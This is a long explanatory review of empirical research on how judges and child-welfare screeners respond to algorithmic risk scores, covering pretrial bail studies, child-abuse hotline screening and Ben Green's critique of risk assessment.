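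The most direct evidence from Kentucky is an earlier paper by Albright, from 2019. It found, as The Intercept reported, that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set cash bail for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. This held even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge, and it is what Green and Chen's theory predicts. However, "moderate" covered scores from 6 to 13 points, and judges also heard about the defendant's record on the phone. If Black defendants in that range tended to have longer records, that could explain some of the gap. The main text of the 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves out the racial comparison, so the finding rests on earlier drafts.

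### What the recommendation added to the score

Kentucky also offers a test of the theory, discussed in connection with the 2021 experiment, that advice changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Judges there could hear the risk level both before and after June 2011. If advice only informs judges, a recommendation based on a level they already know should change nothing, but if it protects them from blame, they should become more lenient wherever the recommendation is lenient.

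In the later version, Albright (2025) found that judges became more lenient in low- and moderate-risk cases, where release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The rate for high-risk cases barely changed.

Part of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law required them to consider it. To exclude this part, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-offs.

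- After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above. Before the law, the difference at the same cut-off was 6.5 points. It reflected the change of label from "high" to "moderate" and a difference in prior felony convictions.
- Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
- At the boundary between low and moderate, the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label matters equally to every judge who hears it, judges were using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law.
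- The other 20% of cases could therefore have contributed up to a fifth of the label's effect to the 6.2 points. Since the label's effect at the high-risk cut-off can be at most 8.1 points, the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got release without money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. The label "low risk" gives a judge no new information about someone arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors. The recommendation still raised the share of these defendants released without money bail by about 15 points, from 66%.

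The reason is less clear. Albright argues that a judge who follows the recommendation can blame the legislature if something goes wrong. But the recommendation was also part of state law, so some judges may have been obeying the law. In either case, the wording of advice seems worth testing for racial effects along with the score, since two courts could attach different recommendations to the same calibrated tool.

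### Virginia: leniency for the young

In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for theft, fraud and drug offences. The state introduced it to identify low-risk offenders who could safely serve a sentence outside prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the score. But judges departed from its recommendations so often and so systematically that Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

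In the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, the main way judges systematically departed from the risk scores was by being lenient to young defendants with high scores. Young people reoffend more, so the score counts youth against a defendant. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they hold a 19-year-old less responsible than a 40-year-old for the same theft. Otherwise, the scores led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

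A judge who is lenient with young defendants may understand the risk score well. The score estimates the chance of another offence, but the judge also considers blame. Following the score strictly would have meant harsher treatment of young defendants, so an agency that treats every override as an error would penalize judges for leniency that many people would defend. Age also complicates comparisons by race, because two defendants with the same score can differ in how much of it comes from their age and how much from their record.

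Stevenson and Doleac's results on race fit the second form of disparate interactions, in which people depart from the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Albright cites them as finding that judges may be more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with identical scores. Like Green and Chen's deviation measure, this pattern involves no comparison with decisions made without a score, so it cannot show that the score made sentencing less equal.

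Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, suggest a more practical explanation for Virginia's overrides. Judges may keep sending low-risk offenders to prison because their area has too few treatment programmes. If such programmes were scarcer where more Black defendants live, a racial gap in overrides would appear even with no difference in how judges read the score, much as in Kentucky.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

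Before-and-after studies leave some doubt about what else changed, so a team including Kosuke Imai and James Greiner of Harvard University ran a randomised trial with real judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use. It gives scores out of six for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses nine factors, mostly criminal history but also age, and does not use race or gender. A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

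The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and judges received the assessment only for even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this "essentially randomized", since nobody chose who got which number. The judge either released the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail. Judges saw the rest of the case file in both groups, so the trial measures what the PSA added to their usual information.

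### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The judge may release someone on a signature bond who then misses court or commits a crime, and this is recorded. The judge may also demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, but the records can't show that, so nobody can say how many of the judges' decisions were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper from the same team, explains that the change in the number of mistakes can still be measured.

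Random assignment means that the two groups contain, apart from chance, the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the score leads judges to give signature bonds to three more of these people in every hundred, then it must also have spared three of them from needless cash bail. So

change in mistakes = change in failures on signature bond − change in successes on signature bond

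An invented example shows the calculation.

| Per 100 people arrested | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a crime or missed court date | 14 | 15 |
| Signature bond, no problems | 56 | 59 |
| Cash bail | 30 | 26 |

For every 100 people, judges with the score make one more lenient mistake and three fewer harsh ones, a net improvement of two. Needless cash bail fell from 19 cases to 16 if 75 of the 100 would have behaved well, and from 24 to 21 if 80 would have. The actual number of needless cases is unknown, but the drop is three either way. A court that considers a new crime worse than needless cash bail can give lenient mistakes more weight.

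The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. The first assumption is reasonable, since most defendants would not behave differently because a judge had read a form. The second is more doubtful. Green and Chen's volunteers made better first guesses after seeing an algorithm's predictions for earlier defendants, mostly by imitating it. If Dane County's judges also learned from the PSA, their decisions in the odd-numbered cases would have changed too, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data to simulate judges whose responses to a score depend on how the trial exposes them to it, and found that this dependence can change the estimated effect.

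### What the trial found

The 2020 paper found that giving judges the PSA had little overall effect on their bail decisions, on what defendants did afterwards, or on existing racial differences in decisions. There were some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky. The 2024 paper, which counts mistakes in the way described above, found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

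The trial offers no support for disparate interactions by race, but it was too small to rule them out. The published analysis covers about 1,900 arrests. If roughly half of those people were non-white and a quarter faced cash bail, the standard error on the difference between the PSA's effects on the two groups would be about four percentage points. Only a difference of around eight points or more would stand out from chance. The extra gap that Green and Chen simulated in 2021 was 1.9 points, and detecting that would take a trial of more than 30,000 cases. (This is a rough calculation and not the researchers' own.)

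Following the PSA's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white people more often than on white people, according to the 2024 paper. Dane County judges who ignored the recommendations may therefore have been avoiding a racial gap, which complicates the idea that judges should follow the tool more closely.

*Triage Score* (2026) extends this research to a second state, using a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. The researchers could see all the information that judges had when they decided, so they could estimate how detained people would have behaved by looking at released people whose files looked the same. This approach assumes that judges don't react to anything outside the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, which is a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin method needs.

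### Do overrides improve on the score?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tested whether judges know things that a pretrial algorithm does not, as supporters of human review expect. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random.

It is hard to separate skill from preference in such a test. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more crimes, but may simply put a higher value on liberty. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 20% of those miss court or are arrested. The researchers ask what that percentage would have been if the judge had released the 70% whom the algorithm ranks safest. If the answer is 17%, the judge's overrides made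 the decisions worse, whatever value the judge puts on liberty. The two percentages would be equal if the judge had followed the algorithm's ranking and changed only the release rate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges reacted more to dramatic events. Judges became harsher, for example, after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

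These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges matched the PSA's accuracy without using it. But the tools were different, and the Dane County comparison did not hold the release rate fixed, so a recommendation could count as wrong for being stricter than the evidence justified. Angelova and colleagues measured the quality of judges' overrides, not the effect of seeing the score, so their study can't show whether judges interpret the same score differently by race. It does support Green and Chen's other finding, that most people cannot tell when to overrule an algorithm. It also suggests that a minority can, and that a court could look for them in its own records.

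Judges also have reasons to follow advice other than its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges who were up for election were much more likely to accept recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

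Judges seem to depart from release recommendations for reasons similar to those seen in the laboratory. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed the recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges often departed from the tool because they penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than it did, which is close to the double-counting that Green and Chen suspected in their volunteers. RAND found that racial disparities in detention would shrink if judges followed the recommendations more often, the opposite of what the Dane County recommendations imply. Closer compliance narrows the racial gap only where judges add more to it than the tool does, so neither result can be applied to another court without checking local data.

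### Rich and poor defendants before 340 judges

The strongest evidence that judges read a score differently depending on who the defendant is comes from a simulation about class. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and asked them to choose between probation, jail and prison. Half of the cases described him as a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and the other half as a computer technician with a degree. Half of the judges also received risk information, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the results.

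| Probability of jail or prison | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by 15.4 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by 15.1. The average for both men barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%. A researcher who looked only at the overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the score had no effect, which is a reason for caution about Dane County's small average effect.

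Skeem and colleagues think the score shifted judges' attention from blame to the risk of another crime. A judge who might otherwise have seen poverty as part of the explanation for the crime, and so found the defendant less to blame, would instead take it as a sign that he will reoffend. This remains a conjecture because the judges never estimated risk, which was Green and Chen's objection to the study.

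About 85 judges read each version of the case, and a rough calculation from the published percentages puts the reversal about 2.8 standard errors from zero. It is unlikely to be chance, although its size is very uncertain. Skeem and colleagues chose a case on the borderline between probation and incarceration, where a defendant's background can matter most, and they expect a weaker effect in a real courtroom. They did not vary the man's race, so the experiment supports disparate interactions by class but did not test for them by race. Risk scores also do not always change judges' decisions much in simulated cases. In *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, having a tool did not significantly change judges' recommendations about where to place hypothetical teenagers, though they did recommend more intensive programmes for the high-risk teenager.

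Unlike in the sentencing study, a risk score helped poor defendants in real bail decisions in Texas. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large county adopted a score. Judges released more people without money bail, and detention fell, mainly among the poor. The two studies are compatible because a defendant who can't pay bail gains the most when a score leads a judge not to require money, whereas at sentencing judges already sympathized with the poorer man, and a score could reduce that sympathy.

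## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Most of the judges studied so far did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The strongest field evidence that people can guard against an algorithm's mistakes comes from a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016, the staff who decide which families to investigate have seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

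### Who calls, what the score predicts and who decides

Callers include friends of the family, anonymous informants and divorced parents who report each other. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse. The other reports, about four fifths of the total, concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. The score can affect only these choices.

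*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the county screens calls. A caseworker takes the call, searches the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker then runs the tool and passes everything to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The caseworker judges the case before seeing the score, as in the condition that worked best in Green and Chen's second experiment.

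The first version of the tool had two models, both using records of child-welfare contact, crime, mental-health care and public benefits. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

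Scores of 15 and above counted as high risk. If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the screen showed a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval.

### A fault that gave staff the wrong scores

For more than a year, the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault and later recalculated the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could then compare the scores staff saw with those they should have seen, for reports between August 2016, when the tool was introduced, and December 2017. Their records began in January 2015, so they could also see how staff decided before they had a score. An ethics board would probably not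 allow an experiment that deliberately gave child-protection staff wrong scores.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked that way by mistake. They were also less likely to follow scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others.

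These results show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but staff may not have noticed any errors in it. The correct score summarises records that staff could look up themselves, so someone who read those records carefully and never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose displayed score was too low.

Staff do seem to have taken some notice of the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share was about equally high when the fault had hidden the label and shown a much lower score, which suggests that the label did not cause the rise. Having the tool may have made staff read the records more closely in every case, though De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this.

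Researchers found no sign that staff followed the tool differently by race. After the county introduced the tool, investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases in both groups.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues simulated using the tool alone to decide which children to investigate, with a cutoff score of 15 or more, and compared the results with staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018. In the published paper, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the simulated rule and 9 under staff decisions.

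County employees then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including several identification numbers for some children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with corrected records in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of children investigated (discretionary reports, corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap |
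|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The disparity in staff decisions hardly changed after the county introduced the tool. Staff "reduced" it only in comparison with a rule the county never used.

The simulated rule also leads to investigations of 59% of Black and white children in the corrected data, while staff investigated 47%. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because, in the original data, it gave about the same number of investigations as staff had carried out. Investigating only the mandatory cases would cover about a quarter of children and produce a gap of 11.7 points. A rule matched to the real number of investigations would probably produce a gap of between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still wider than the gap in staff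 decisions.

Staff could have narrowed the gap without correcting any racial bias. The original data show how often they agreed with the simulated rule.

| Share that staff investigated (original data) | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule would have investigated | 68% | 65% |
| When the rule would not have investigated | 45% | 40% |

These shares are calculated from the percentages that Cheng and colleagues report. Staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children, whether or not the rule recommended investigation. The overall gap still shrank because staff often disagreed with the rule, which was the main source of the gap. If staff had investigated 67% of the children above the cut-off and 43% of those below it, regardless of race, a gap of 20 points would have fallen to about 5. By Green and Chen's deviation measure, staff departed from the algorithm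 slightly to the disadvantage of Black children. This may only mean that Black children within each category had higher scores, since a larger share of Black children above the cut-off also had the mandatory label.

### Why staff disagreed with the score

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. The workers' most common complaint was that the tool gave too much weight to contact with public services. The county has records of a family's public mental-health care, but not of care covered by private insurance. The county has replied that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families compared with similar families who did not receive them.

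Staff also pointed out that the tool did not properly account for the allegation itself. In one case the researchers observed, a family with many earlier reports scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so a caseworker saw no point in an investigation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes another caseworker, who dismissed a years-old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they never looked at race.

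The practices staff described would reduce the gap if Black families have more contact with public services, as earlier research suggests. But the interviews took place three years after the decisions, when the county was using a new version of the tool. The researchers also showed staff the racial figures before asking how they kept their decisions fair, which may have prompted some of the answers.

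A narrower gap could mean that staff spared Black families needless investigations, or that they missed Black children in danger. Accuracy figures do not show which happened. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the simulated rule was right more often than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

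Even with perfect records, the decision to investigate would affect the outcome used to judge it. The county can remove a child more easily once it is investigating the family, and a removal can make the decision look correct. Staff also told the researchers that they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge, not trying to predict foster care.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

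Hospital records avoid much of this problem, because the agency does not decide which children get hurt. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. The same research group that built Allegheny's tool built this one, but its score came without a recommendation or a mandatory label.

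Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (0.13 per child, compared with 0.17 for other children; p = 0.068). A combined index of six hospital outcomes linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. All six improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence is only moderate.

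The teams did not investigate more often, either overall or for children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation.

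The evidence on race is much weaker, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar, but one of the groups in this comparison had only 23 children. The gaps in hospital outcomes by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

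Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. The rule would have widened the gaps in investigations for Hispanic and low-income children. Under realistic assumptions, children's health was better with the teams' decisions than with the rule, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can help professionals, but weaker evidence that professionals with a score do better than the score alone.

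### Evaluations, complaints and a changed tool

The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The new version no longer predicted repeat reports, which can come from feuding relatives as well as from real danger. It also stopped using public benefits as a predictor and added a low-risk label that makes "do not investigate" the default. De-Arteaga's and Cheng's figures all describe the first version.

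Two evaluations by Stanford University researchers, both commissioned by the county, were broadly favourable. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the racial gap in investigations had narrowed, though the gap in accuracy may have widened. The second evaluation, which the county summarises in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), estimated that the gap in investigations had narrowed by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. It compared 2015–16 with October 2019 to March 2021, which includes the first year of the pandemic. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for discretionary reports, but it also fell by 18% for the abuse reports that the tool never affects, so something other than the tool was clearly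 changing the county's decisions.

Critics have focused on race and disability. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures. The Associated Press reported the same year that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Oregon dropped its own child-welfare algorithm in 2022.

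Allegheny County still uses its screening tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that the score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The department's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm". A supervisor who believed the second description would give the score too much weight, because removal also depends on what the county and the courts decide.

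### What the screeners had that the volunteers lacked

Green and Chen's volunteers saw almost no information beyond what the model used. Allegheny's screeners heard the allegation, which the score largely left out, and could open the records used to calculate the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed.

Child-welfare staff also have colleagues to consult and more time than online volunteers, who spend only seconds on each case. In Colorado, a quarter of the team discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the score helped most in these and other complicated cases.

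Extra information is not enough on its own, since the judges had it too. But the judges had a harder task, because predicting what a defendant will do is harder than finding a missing record in a file. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could predict better than a correctly calculated score, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners would resist a score calculated with missing data.

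The screeners' record weakens Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight of algorithms, at least for errors that trained staff can check. But it supports Green and Chen's earlier argument that testing an algorithm for fairness reveals little about whether the decisions are fair, because the simulated rule and the staff using the same scores produced very different racial gaps.

Even trained staff may use a score less than its designers hope. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They explained their disagreements with the tool much as Allegheny's staff did, saying it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. These reasons may be sound, but caseworkers could give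 them just as easily when the score was right.

The skill of correcting the tool's errors may also fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new hires who have never screened calls without the tool would be as good at this. Child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screeners, recommends that agencies find ways to preserve experienced workers' knowledge when they introduce an algorithm.

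## Should governments use risk scores? Green's argument and the replies

Child-welfare screeners and bail judges show how much depends on the people who use a risk score. Ben Green also argues that a court can do wrong by relying on a score even if it is accurate, passes every fairness test and influences the judge in the same way for every defendant.

Green set out the first version of this argument in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), while pretrial scores were spreading quickly. In 2017 a quarter of Americans lived in a place that used one, up from a tenth four years earlier. Democrats and Republicans supported the scores, as did some prosecutors and defence organisations. They expected scores to replace judges' prejudices with objective estimates, and expected this to reduce jailing and racial inequality. Green disputes both expectations.

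### Where the discretion goes

Green answers the first by arguing that a score moves human discretion to less visible places. Developers decide what counts as risk, and they count the crimes a released defendant might commit but not the harm jail does. Staff interpret the answers to questionnaires. In one study Green cites, staff played down risk factors for members of minorities who had committed minor offences and interpreted them harshly for sexual or violent offenders. Officials decide which scores to call "high risk", and the top category of some tools has a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%.

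Officials can also change the cut-offs later. In New Jersey, courts released several defendants facing gun charges, and police then rearrested them. The Attorney General's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) altered its own tool to recommend detention in every case.

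The examples show that knowing a court uses a risk score is very little help in predicting how many people it will jail. None of this shows that judges would do better without the scores, and Green accepts that any reform leaves some room for discretion.

### A score that is never wrong

Green's moral argument starts from the conflict between fairness measures, which arises because groups reoffend at different rates. Most researchers take those rates as given and look for the best compromise. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this approach "formal algorithmic fairness". It examines a single decision, such as release or jail, and leaves out why the groups differed beforehand and what happens to people afterwards.

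The flaw is easiest to see if the court has a score that never makes a mistake. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 defendants, 40 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A perfect score labels exactly those people high risk. It is calibrated, its error rates are zero in both groups, and the conflict between fairness measures disappears. But if the court jails everyone labelled high, it jails group A at twice the rate of group B. The release rates are 60% and 80%, a ratio of 75%, so the perfect score fails the four-fifths rule. (The argument is Green's, but the numbers are not.)

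Whether that is unjust depends on why the groups differ. Green argues that Black Americans commit crimes at higher rates because of segregation, underfunded schools and the war on drugs, and that biased arrest records explain only part of the recorded gap. In his view, jailing people based on accurate predictions then punishes them for the conditions society put them in, and the score's fairness tests make the result look neutral.

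This example also shows a weak step in the 2020 article. Green treated calibration as a form of formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, and equal error rates as a form of substantive equality, which means more equal outcomes between groups. The impossibility theorem then seemed to prove that formal equality must produce substantive inequality in an unequal society. But the perfect score has equal error rates, and using it still jails twice as many people from group A, so equal error rates cannot be what substantive equality requires. In the later article, Green says that equal error rates do not prevent the injustices that come with accurate predictions, and declines to define substantive equality with a formula.

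One objection is that everyone jailed under the perfect score would otherwise have committed a crime or missed court, and some of those crimes have victims. Green replies by citing a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which found that pretrial detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. The study compared defendants who happened to get strict or lenient judges, so its results apply mainly to borderline cases, where judges disagree, and much less to defendants whom almost every judge would detain.

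A judge with perfect foresight and no computer would produce exactly the same gap as a perfect score. The perfect-score argument therefore counts against jailing people for their predicted risk by any method, and Green needs a further premise to explain why scores in particular do harm.

### Does a score make jail look fairer?

That premise is legitimation, the idea that a reform can weaken the demand to change a process by making it look fair. Green points out that the Supreme Court approved jailing defendants before trial because they were predicted to be dangerous only in 1987, over a dissent that called the practice incompatible with fundamental rights. Reformers who promote risk scores now present such detention as part of a modern system.

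The premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Green draws parallels with diversity training, which can create an impression of fairness without improving diversity, and with the right to a lawyer, which may make harsh outcomes easier to accept. Probation staff have also said that scores make their decisions easier to defend. But a score can also make leniency easier to defend. Albright attributed the extra releases in Kentucky to judges being able to point to the state's recommendation if something went wrong.

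Researchers could test this directly by checking whether support for ending cash bail or limiting detention fell in places that adopted risk scores, compared with similar places that did not. Green offers no such comparison. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS set off a national argument about racial disparity in criminal justice.

The argument also depends on how Green defines success. In the 2020 article, Green judges reforms by the aims of prison abolition, a movement to reduce the use of jail and prison and eventually replace them. Someone who wants courts to jail the right defendants, but not necessarily fewer of them, could accept most of Green's facts and still favour a good risk score.

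### Changing what comes before and after

Green proposes two kinds of reform, one before the decision and one after it. The "relational" kind aims to reduce differences between groups before anyone reaches court, for example through schooling, welfare and affordable housing, or by decriminalising conduct that the law once used to target minorities. If groups A and B reoffended at the same rate, one score could satisfy all the fairness measures.

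The "structural" kind reduces the harm a high score does to the person who gets it. If the court jails for 30 days everyone the perfect score labels high, group A's defendants serve an average of 12 days each and group B's serve 6. If the court jails only a quarter of them and gives the others practical help and supervision, the averages fall to 3 days and 1.5. The gap shrinks from 6 days to 1.5 with no change to the score. (These figures are invented too.) Green cites a 2020 study of places that had stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no observed rise in reoffending, and also cites support programmes that lowered the risk of reoffending.

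Algorithms can still have a role. Several states use them to clear old criminal records, and statistical analysis helped campaigners document how police stop-and-frisk searches affected minorities. Green also accepts ordinary fairness tests where the difference between groups does not come from social hierarchy and the decision does not add to that hierarchy, though few decisions about jail or public benefits would qualify.

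Green acknowledges weaknesses in this programme. People will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, many of the best reforms will not be achievable soon, and equality competes with other values. The programme gives reformers a list of questions but no particular policy. A county court that must decide this month whether to buy a scoring tool cannot improve the schools, but it may be able to stop detaining people for misdemeanours.

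### How far this depends on the experiments

Green and Chen's experiments support a different objection, that people respond unevenly to a fair score. Either objection could be right without the other. Even if every judge read scores as even-handedly as the Dane County trial suggests they might, judges following the perfect score would still jail group A twice as often. Someone who sees nothing wrong with jailing high-risk defendants should still worry if the same score influences judges more when the defendant is Black.

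The 2020 article combines the two in one claim, that scores are "indeterminate", meaning that adopting one does not guarantee any particular result. Green supports this with the 2019 experiments and with evidence from Kentucky, Virginia and Cook County, Illinois. In Cook County, judges departed from the tool 85% of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. Evidence since then has been mixed, with racial gaps in some places and none in others. This is consistent with the claim that scores are indeterminate, but less so with the same article's statement that judges' decisions with scores are "rife with biases".

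### The comparison with unaided judges

Supporters of scores reply that the alternative is a judge working alone. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They estimated that an algorithm choosing whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

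To get round the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, which makes the judges' caseloads comparable. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The outcomes of all 90 are on record. The algorithm ranks those 90 by risk and "jails" the ten riskiest, which leaves 80 people whose behaviour is known. If 12 of them committed crimes, against 16 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has reduced crime by a quarter at the same jailing rate. (The numbers are an illustration.)

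The simulated algorithm could also reduce racial gaps because its designers could constrain it. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* describes versions in which no race could make up a larger share of the people jailed than of all defendants. A court might not be free to copy this because, as Green notes, US law would in many cases forbid setting an explicitly higher risk threshold for Black defendants.

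Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the simulation, later wrote more generally that the system "routinely fails at its central mission". Judges treat similar defendants differently, and the same judge can vary from one day to the next. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) also found, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, that algorithms predicted reoffending better than people in three of four datasets. The advantage was particularly clear when people got no immediate feedback, as judges usually don't, but the participants were not judges.

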